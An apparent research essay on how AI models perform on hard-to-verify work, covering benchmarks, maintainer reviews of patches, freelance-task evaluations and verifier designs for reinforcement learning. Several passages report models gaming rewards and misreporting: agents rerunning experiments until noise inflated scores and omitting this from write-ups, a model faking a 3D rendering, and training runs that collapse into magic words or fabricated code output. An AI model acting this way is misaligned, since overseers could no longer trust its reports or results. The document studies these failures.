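The two scores rise together and are perfectly correlated, because one is always 60 percent of the other. Someone who saw only the first two years would have good evidence for Anthropic's description and none against Ord's. So a high correlation between benchmarks can't settle the question, especially if most of the benchmarks are checkable.

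Models may plausibly level off at a lower skill on work that has no verifier. Without a reward, a model has to learn mainly from human examples, and it may have trouble becoming much better than the people who wrote them. With an exact checker, it can discover methods that no person has used, as chess programs did. But human examples don't set a strict limit, because a model could do better than each person it learned from by combining the knowledge of many specialists or making fewer careless mistakes than any of them.

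Even if scores on judgment tasks level off, the graders may be the cause. Graders who accept only 90 percent of good work will never give a model more than about 90 percent, however good it gets. To show that models have stopped improving, someone would have to find that expert human work still scores higher with the same graders and that newer models aren't closing the gap.

METR's results on evaluation design fit either view. The ratings rose along with the horizon, as we would expect from Anthropic's description, but they are still near the bar and could plateau there.

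### Persuasion without an exact checker

Models can excel at work that has no exact checker, such as persuasion. No program can determine, without judgment, how persuasive an argument is. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

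This is a serious counterexample to the view that models will stay below expert level wherever there is no exact checker. It is weaker against Wei's version, which depends on how fast, cheap and reliable the feedback is, because persuasion has a fairly good verifier in its audience. A researcher can ask people what they think before and after a conversation, or measure how much money they give.

Individual reactions are noisy, but a researcher can average them. Suppose a conversation moves people's opinions by an average of 5 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A researcher can learn almost nothing from one conversation, but the average of 400 has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{400}$, or 1 point, which is accurate enough to tell a good approach from a useless one within a day. A lab might have to wait years for a single result from a new research direction.

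Models have other advantages at persuasion. Their training text contains a huge number of speeches, advertisements and arguments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has also long rewarded answers that people prefer, and writing such answers is a skill similar to persuasion. A model can therefore become persuasive without anyone setting out to make it so.

However, a donation shows only that the appeal was persuasive, not that the charity was a good choice or that the donor will be glad about it next month. An AI system that is excellent at winning arguments could still be poor at telling which side is right, and METR's result on philosophical arguments suggests that some models are.

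### Missing reward, missing data or a harder task

When a model does badly at work that is hard to check, the lack of a verifier is only one possible reason. A model that writes weak legal strategies may never have practiced, because nobody could score its attempts. Its training data may also contain few good examples, because law firms keep their strategies private. Or perhaps the task is just harder, and takes most lawyers years to learn too. A lab would look for a better verifier in the first case and buy documents in the second. In the third, it might only have to wait for a more capable model.

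Some of the largest gaps in performance between tasks have little to do with how easily the work can be checked. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are about as long for maths as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by sight. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for visual tasks. METR attributes the gap to problems such as poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, even though it is easy to check whether the coffee has been made.

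Another METR experiment shows that a task can be hard even when it has a precise score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and the time of the experiment, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run on improving it. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

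METR estimates that human contributors need about 16 hours for each 1 percent improvement, which costs around $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, people would achieve about 4 percent for $10,000. That estimate is very uncertain, and newer models might do better. Still, the models had an objective number to improve, so their small gains can't be explained by a missing verifier.

The speedrun does lack one of Wei's other properties, because its feedback takes a lot of compute. Each serious idea needs a training run, and a 1 percent gain may need several before anyone can distinguish it from noise. Most of the human effort also went into ideas that didn't work. And volunteers had worked on the record for nearly two years, so they had presumably already found the easiest improvements.

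In late 2026, agents inside OpenAI succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks but only 43 percent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. This is also the reverse of what checkability alone would predict, since code is usually easier to test than a message is to judge. The communication tasks may have been shorter, though, or people may have judged them less strictly. Length does matter, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 46 percent success on tasks of two to four hours and 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

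An experiment could separate the three explanations. A lab would choose two kinds of work, one with an exact checker and one without, that take people equally long and that people fail equally often. It would then take three copies of the same model and, for the work without a checker, train one on experts' scores for its attempts, another on examples of expert work without scores, and the third on neither.

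If the scores closed most of the gap with the checkable work, the missing reward would be the main cause. If the examples closed it, the cause would be missing data. If the gap disappeared even for the third copy once the tasks were matched for difficulty, it would not be due to the lack of a verifier. At $50 per expert score, as in the earlier example, scoring eight attempts at each of 5,000 tasks would cost $2 million.

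## What do end-to-end evaluations find that exact checks miss?

A cheaper way to look for what exact checks miss is to have people decide whether they would use work that has already passed one. This is an end-to-end evaluation, which judges work by whether it serves its final purpose, as when a client decides whether to pay for a design.

Work often does worse in end-to-end evaluations than on automatic checks, and the remedy depends on the reason. More training would help if the model can't do the rest of the job, while a better prompt may be enough if nobody asked it to do the rest. Neither helps if the work is good but is waiting for an overworked colleague to review it.

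### Code that works but isn't ready to use

In its *Research Update* (August 2025), METR applied both standards to the same software. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 fixes and new features for two large open-source projects. These tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the human author's tests, which the agent couldn't see, 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 points.

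METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions to see whether a maintainer could merge them, meaning accept them into the project, without much further work. None qualified, including the four that had passed every test. The researchers looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
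| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Four submissions are too few for small differences between the columns to mean anything, and only the first row shows a large difference. The tests therefore seem to have been a poor guide to anything except whether the code worked.

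Many of the problems were easy to repair. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the average task. If that is right, an agent that never produced a mergeable submission could still have saved someone much of the work.

METR thinks better prompts, with examples from each project, might close some of the gap. That is plausible for documentation and formatting, where projects have their own rules. It is less plausible for the missing tests, because METR had already spent a few hours refining the agent's instructions, mainly those on testing and version control.

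### What maintainers reject

METR's researchers weren't the projects' maintainers, and they read only 15 submissions. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), also by METR, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real software issues, and 265 of them had passed its tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

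The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68 percent of them. METR used that figure to correct for noise in the reviews. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50 percent, because 34 is half of 68. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

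The adjustment may be too small. METR acknowledges that reviewers might have recognized some of the human patches. If they accepted the patches they recognized more readily, they would accept fewer than 68 percent of equally good patches they had never seen.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly for poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. The Decoder emphasizes that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. The 24-point gap therefore includes both errors that better tests could catch and qualities that the tests were never meant to measure.

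Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were unable to satisfy a maintainer.

Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't score. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so the size of the gap probably depends on how a lab trains its models.

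It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Across the five models, adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the estimate falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no real evidence of a difference. The study includes no models released in 2026.

### Tests that reject correct code

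Exact checks can also reject correct work. METR showed maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI found far more errors of this kind when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4 percent of them, or 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were flawed.

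METR's lower figure could still be right for its sample, which was small and came from only three projects. A patch can also be wrong even if the test is too strict.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts OpenAI's earlier advice that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five experienced software engineers then reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 tasks as broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

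Some tests require details that the instructions leave out. For example, a task might ask for an error message when a user enters a negative number, while the hidden test checks for the original programmer's exact wording. A model that writes a different but equally clear message will fail. Other tests are too lenient. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

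The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70 percent, so the best models must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were lenient or because the models guessed what the tests required. The benchmark's main attraction was that its answers didn't need human review, but finding these flaws took 1,430 human reviews.

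### Rediscovering a published method

Patches and training experiments are small parts of software and research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can carry out a whole research project. The test uses a recent paper that the models hadn't seen, about SDPO, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method that improved on a strong existing one as much as SDPO does.

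Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

The models' reports were misleading. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score. If a useless method's score has a standard deviation of one point between runs, reporting the best of 20 runs will show a gain of nearly two points on average. Transcripts showed that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

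Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which should have made the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. Missing instructions can hardly explain that, so these models seem to have had trouble carrying out an idea as well as finding one. But this is one paper, and Owen and Bye write that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

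### Two rejected papers

Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Researchers behind two unpublished papers wrote down the papers' main questions, and agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars in computing and model access to try to answer them. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both of the papers the agents produced.

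*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology article by members of the team, explains the rejections. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the expert reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

The agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, so a missing instruction wasn't the main problem here either. Reviews from their AI tools included many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of trying something else. A more accurate reviewer would not have helped, because the agents weren't changing their approach in response to the reviews they already had.

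The evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result.

Models do much better at a narrower part of research. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designed experiments on a fixed problem and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Sherburn measured how much compute the model needed to match the best human expert's score. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

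By this measure, the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their performance, measured by final scores, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no sign of accelerating.

These results are compatible with those of Kirgis and colleagues if models are good at pursuing a stated goal but worse at deciding what is worth pursuing. Some of the difference may also be progress, since Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8. METR's ratings of how well models design evaluations rose to borderline within a year, which suggests that newer models are getting better at less defined work too.

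### What a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. When the benchmark came out, the best agent's rate was 2.5 percent. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports rates of 15.8 percent for Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5.

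That is a sixfold increase in about eight months, but not all of it is due to better models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the setup, which gives agents more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticizes the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it. The Center for AI Safety says it paired the newer models with stronger software of this kind. Running the old models with the new software would show how much a lack of suitable tools and feedback, rather than a lack of ability, had limited them.

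Judging a finished product sometimes takes more than a glance. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, and a judge could only tell by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, summarizes a November 2026 test of six newer models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of benchmark results. A single pass mark doesn't show how close the models came.

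### More code, but not more users

An evaluation of finished work still doesn't measure whether anyone uses it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

The drop from 180 to 30 could come from limited review capacity rather than bad code. Suppose a team used to write ten changes a week and could review 13. With AI, it writes 28, or 180 percent more, but it can still review only 13. Releases therefore rise by 30 percent, and 15 more changes join the review queue each week. Adding a reviewer would increase releases immediately, but a better coding model would only lengthen the queue.

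Bad code could produce the same figures. If the team reviewed all 28 changes and rejected 15, it would also release 13. Someone would have to look at the unreleased changes to know whether they were rejected or never reviewed. Developers may also be making more small edits, which would increase activity without adding much to release.

Download counts are even harder to interpret. Demand for new software is limited, so even excellent releases may compete for the same users. A program that saves a small hospital a lot of work may also have very few downloads. Downloads are closer to the purpose of software than the number of code changes is, but they are still a proxy.

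### Seventeen minutes or two hours?

OpenAI has published data on tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent on four- to eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved code for running finished models.

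*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had a success rate of only 29 percent at building the environments that labs use to train and evaluate models. People therefore still had to do much of the work of building verifiers.

In Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the improvement may not be real. Success would rise without a better model if researchers learned to avoid the tasks agents fail, but the figures would understate the progress if they began to delegate harder ones.

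Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such data show benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and he believes the gap is growing.

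The 80 percent threshold matters a lot here. A rough calculation can apply the curve from METR's time horizons to OpenAI's success rates, treating the two groups as tasks of three and six hours:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

At 50 percent reliability, the length of task the agents can complete doubles about every five months, only slightly more slowly than on METR's benchmark, but at 80 percent it hardly changes. Each column is based on only two numbers, and the bottom row extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. METR warns of a similar problem with its own method: better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80 percent horizon. Naam is right that the agents' reliable range is short, but his claim that the gap is growing depends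 heavily on the level of reliability required.

Part of the gap also comes from how people measure task length. As Naam acknowledges, METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold.

Real work is also messier than a benchmark, and messiness can lower success rates whether a person or a program does the scoring. Witkin points out that in METR's original study, where a program scored every task, no model succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half. Those models are old, and newer ones may do better.

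Feedback from people accounts for some of the agents' successes. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. An agent that fails alone may therefore still do most of a job with human help, which METR's coding agents didn't get.

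Other parts of the research process can hold back progress even when agents succeed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the average number of experiments among researchers running them reached a record in August, but agents rarely did high-level planning. Researchers credited people with every main idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae, some described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's coding agent.

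OpenAI's researchers still find the agents useful. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest model to having both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that succeeds at fewer than half its tasks can save a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46 percent of three-hour tasks, and its failed attempts are worthless. Delegating saves a researcher about 68 minutes per task on average if checking each attempt takes 15 minutes, but loses about seven minutes if checking takes 90.

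## Can hard-to-check work be turned into a training signal?

If a lab could score code for readability or a research plan for soundness as easily as it scores a maths answer, it could train models on the parts of a job that reviewers now reject. Researchers have built several kinds of verifier for this purpose, and which kind can help depends on why the task is hard to check.

### What gets in the way of a check

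Often the only obstacle is the cost of expert judgment. A senior lawyer can tell a good legal memo from a bad one but may need an hour to do it. A lab can pay for a few hundred of the lawyer's judgments, measure how often a cheaper judge agrees with them, and decide whether that rate is high enough.

Delay is a harder problem. A plan for entering a new market is much easier to judge after six months than on the day someone writes it. A lab could ask users weeks later how a plan worked out, but the answers would arrive too slowly for training that needs new scores at every step. The lab could instead train a judge to predict the outcomes, but it would have to wait for the real outcomes to check whether the predictions were accurate.

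People may also disagree about quality. Two editors can rank the same essays differently, and more time or money won't show that one of them is wrong. A lab can pick one editor's standard, but the model will then learn that editor's taste. *benchmarking real work* similarly distinguishes tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks where it is hard to tell whether the goal was met. A better judge helps only with the second kind.

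The worst case is work that no expert can assess, such as a theory proposed by a model. A judge can still score the theory, but there are no expert scores to test the judge against. Mathematics can avoid this problem because a program can check a formal proof that no person can follow. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* also describes tasks that are unsafe to verify, because the conclusive test would be to build something dangerous.

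### Comparing answers with an expert's

The smallest change to RLVR is to keep the answer key but use a model to compare answers against it. An expert writes a reference answer to each question, and the model in training writes several answers in its own words. A judge model reads the question, the reference and one of the answers, then outputs yes or no for whether the answer agrees with the reference. A program converts each yes to a reward of 1 and each no to 0, and the rest of training is unchanged.

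A judge can recognize a correct answer that a simple program rejects because of its wording. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that rule-based checkers reject 7 to 14 percent of correct answers in maths, on average, but 42 to 65 percent in general science.

In a maths experiment that the survey describes, Xu and colleagues kept a rule-based checker and had a small model recheck the answers it rejected. The trained model scored 54.46 instead of 51.82, and each training step took only 6 percent longer. The gain is useful, but maths already had a fairly good checker.

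The evidence from other subjects is less direct. Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, cites a study by Su and colleagues in which different models largely agreed on such judgments in medicine, chemistry, economics and education when they had an expert's reference answer. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel was only about as informative as two independent judges.

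Some methods reward the model without a judge, based on the probability it assigns to the expert's answer after its own reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, one such reward ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a model judge and 61 percent for a rule-based checker.

All of these methods reduce the cost of scoring, since a lab pays for each reference answer once and can use it to score thousands of attempts. They can't help with a question that nobody has answered. They may also penalize a model for improving on the expert, because a better answer may not match the reference.

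### Scoring with a rubric

For many requests, such as a letter of complaint or advice to a patient, no single reference answer would do. A lab can instead use a rubric reward. Someone writes a list of criteria for the request and gives each a weight $w_j$. A model judge reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion, setting $s_j$ to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A simple version of the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

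$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what she can take for the pain of a sprained ankle. A doctor writes five criteria, and the model produces two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen and aspirin | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 | Yes | Yes |
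| Tells her to ask a pharmacist before taking it for several days | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends resting and raising the ankle | 1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | 15 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Answer B also tells her to take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, which is twice the usual maximum and could seriously damage her liver. None of the criteria cover the dose, so B gets the higher reward and training makes answers like it more likely.

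A perfect judge would have given the same scores. The doctor could add a sixth criterion, worth 10 points, for not recommending an unsafe dose. A would then score 0.88 and B 0.60. But the doctor would have to anticipate the unsafe dose, and a model that writes thousands of answers will run into omissions in the criteria that nobody anticipated.

A rubric is better when it is written with an expert's answer as a reference. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize, a model trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, while a model trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0. Because both models were trained on rubrics, this comparison doesn't measure how much rubrics themselves add to training.

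Mahmoud and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, studied how such training changes answers. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't really meet grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. Yet when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they still preferred those from the untrained model on 78.4 percent of prompts. The trained model met more of the criteria, but its answers seem to have got worse in ways the criteria didn't cover.

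An incomplete rubric isn't always so damaging. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, removing criteria lowered scores only gradually, whereas reversing their meaning cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. Rubrics can also make up for a less accurate judge. A judge using a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test, but it trained better models. An omission probably matters less when the missing quality usually accompanies the listed ones. A doctor who gives the right warnings usually gives a safe dose too, but a model rewarded only for the warnings may not.

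### Translating the work so that a program can check it

A third approach is to translate the work into a formal language that a program can check exactly. In maths, a model restates a question and a proposed answer as a theorem in Lean, and a model tries to prove it. If Lean accepts the proof, the answer earns a reward, without anyone having to supply an answer key.

A lab without an answer key can have a model answer each question several times and reward the most common answer. This works for a while, but the model may grow more confident in its mistakes. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. To fix this, JURY-RL has Lean check a proof of the most common answer. Averaged over nine benchmarks, one model trained this way, without an answer key, scored 35.40, compared with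 35.56 when trained with the true answers.

The weak point of using Lean to check answers is the translation into Lean, which Lean can't check. Only 84.5 percent of the answers that passed JURY-RL's translation and proof were correct. Even careful human translations contain errors. An audit of five collections of Lean problems reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were true for trivial reasons and others that nobody could prove.

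Outside maths, people can try something similar by replacing a vague standard with a precise one. Ball suggests replacing "well-supported claim" with a requirement that every factual statement cite one of the documents provided. A program can check that each statement has such a citation, but not whether the document supports the statement.

Ball tested this idea by having five people judge 500 model outputs in three ways. He measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When he asked whether an output was good medical advice, kappa was 0.42. When he asked whether it recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged the reasons a patient shouldn't take them, kappa rose to 0.73. When the annotators ran a written policy as a program and reported any violation, kappa reached 0.98.

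Ball concludes that most requirements become objective once people fix the context. But he also changed the question. Medical advice can recommend only approved drugs, include every warning, and still be for the wrong disease. The last figure is hardly surprising, since people who run the same program should get the same result.

Training on such rules makes models follow them. Ball, whose company developed the method, reports 81 percent fewer violations than with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. The comparison, which covers 109,500 examples in six domains, counts violations of the written rules, so it can't show whether the rules captured what people wanted.

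### When the verifier makes random mistakes

All three methods use a model somewhere in the scoring, and models make mistakes. The damage depends on whether those mistakes are random or systematic. Errors are random if the verifier's chance of misjudging an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct. They are systematic if that chance also depends on something else about the answer, such as its format or a particular word, so the model being trained can learn to trigger or avoid the errors.

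Suppose a verifier accepts a share $\rho_0$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho_1$ of correct ones. On average, a correct answer then earns this much more than a wrong one:

$$J = 1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$$

A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. On a set of 500 competition maths problems, according to the survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.9. A model judge rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.5. If the judge's errors were random, training would still push the model being trained in the right direction, but more slowly.

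Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.02 percent on the maths problems, compared with 75.85 percent with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were reversed.

A lab that knows the error rates can also correct for them. One of the two corrections that Cai and colleagues propose replaces each observed reward $\tilde{R}$ with

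$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

If the verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, the first correction changes the reward for a pass to about 1.14 and for a fail to about −0.29. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The second correction needs only the false-rejection rate, $\rho_1$, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by having a small model judge recheck a random sample of rejected answers. But both corrections treat the errors as random. In a later study by Zhu and Kang, the second correction failed when the answer key contained mistakes that the model tended to make.

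### When a model can learn the mistake

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, put systematic errors into a verifier on purpose. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where they always knew the right answer, and adjusted the difficulty so that correct rewards would take the models from about 20 percent accuracy to about 90. They then gave the verifier one kind of mistake at a time:

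| The verifier's mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reverses some rewards at random | Mostly a delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common piece of formatting | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

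When the verifier rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic. Wrongly accepting answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting them. Within about 50 steps of training with the verifier that accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward, so the rewards provided little signal for further improvement.

The difference between "Certainly" and "python" comes from the behavior that accompanied each word. A model that began with "Certainly" usually did the sum properly. A model that mentioned Python wrote code, didn't run it, and made up the output. For one sum whose answer is 79.637, it reported −33.054. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with correct rewards.

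To measure this, Egashira and colleagues took the answers $S_t$ that contained a phrase $t$ and averaged the advantage $A^*$ that a perfect verifier would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

If $C(t)$ is negative, answers with the phrase are worse than average. Rewarding such a phrase tends to cause a collapse if the phrase is common at the start of training. If it is rare, the model tends to drop it before it does any harm. A phrase with a positive $C(t)$ tends to cause a plateau.

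The verifier's overall error rate poorly predicted how much its errors harmed training. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to delay progress that would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. If the perfect verifier were an expert paid $50 an answer, checking at these rates over 500 steps of 256 answers each would cost $640,000 in the first case and $3.2 million in the second.

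### Weak tests that did little harm

Errors in a real verifier may be harder to exploit than a magic word. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied short Python problems whose original tests, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs. One group of models trained with those tests, and another trained on the same problems with about a hundred different tests per problem. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and success criteria before collecting the data.

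After 400 steps, the models trained with the weak tests scored 0.20 points lower on new problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the loss. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points. During training, those models had received 8.37 points more reward. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases in which a program was rewarded under the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and found that about 48 percent of the programs were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the stronger tests.

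These models don't seem to have learned to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, one word earned a reward on every question. By contrast, these models had no single trick to learn, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is usually no use on the next.

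Zhang's result is reassuring only for small models and short training. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training raised their scores on new problems by only about 2 to 3 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a large part of that gain. In the main model family, the loss was larger, at 1.60 points, on new problems whose original tests were weak. Zhang treats this finding as exploratory, and it didn't clearly recur in the other two families.

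Model judges are a bigger worry, because the same meaningless answer can fool them repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi report that such answers, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, fooled Llama-3-70B 81 percent of the time on average and OpenAI's o1 6 percent of the time. In one training run against a vulnerable judge, 94 percent of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Developers can train a judge to reject known tricks, but a new search still found others that worked 9 to 31 percent of the time.

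### More light, or only a dimmer lamp?

These methods widen the range of work a lab can train on, but their value depends on what they replace. A lab that replaces a sound test suite with a model judge loses accuracy and makes cheating easier. It does better to keep the exact checker and use a judge only for the answers the checker rejects, as Xu and colleagues did. If the work had no score before, even a mediocre judge may be an improvement.

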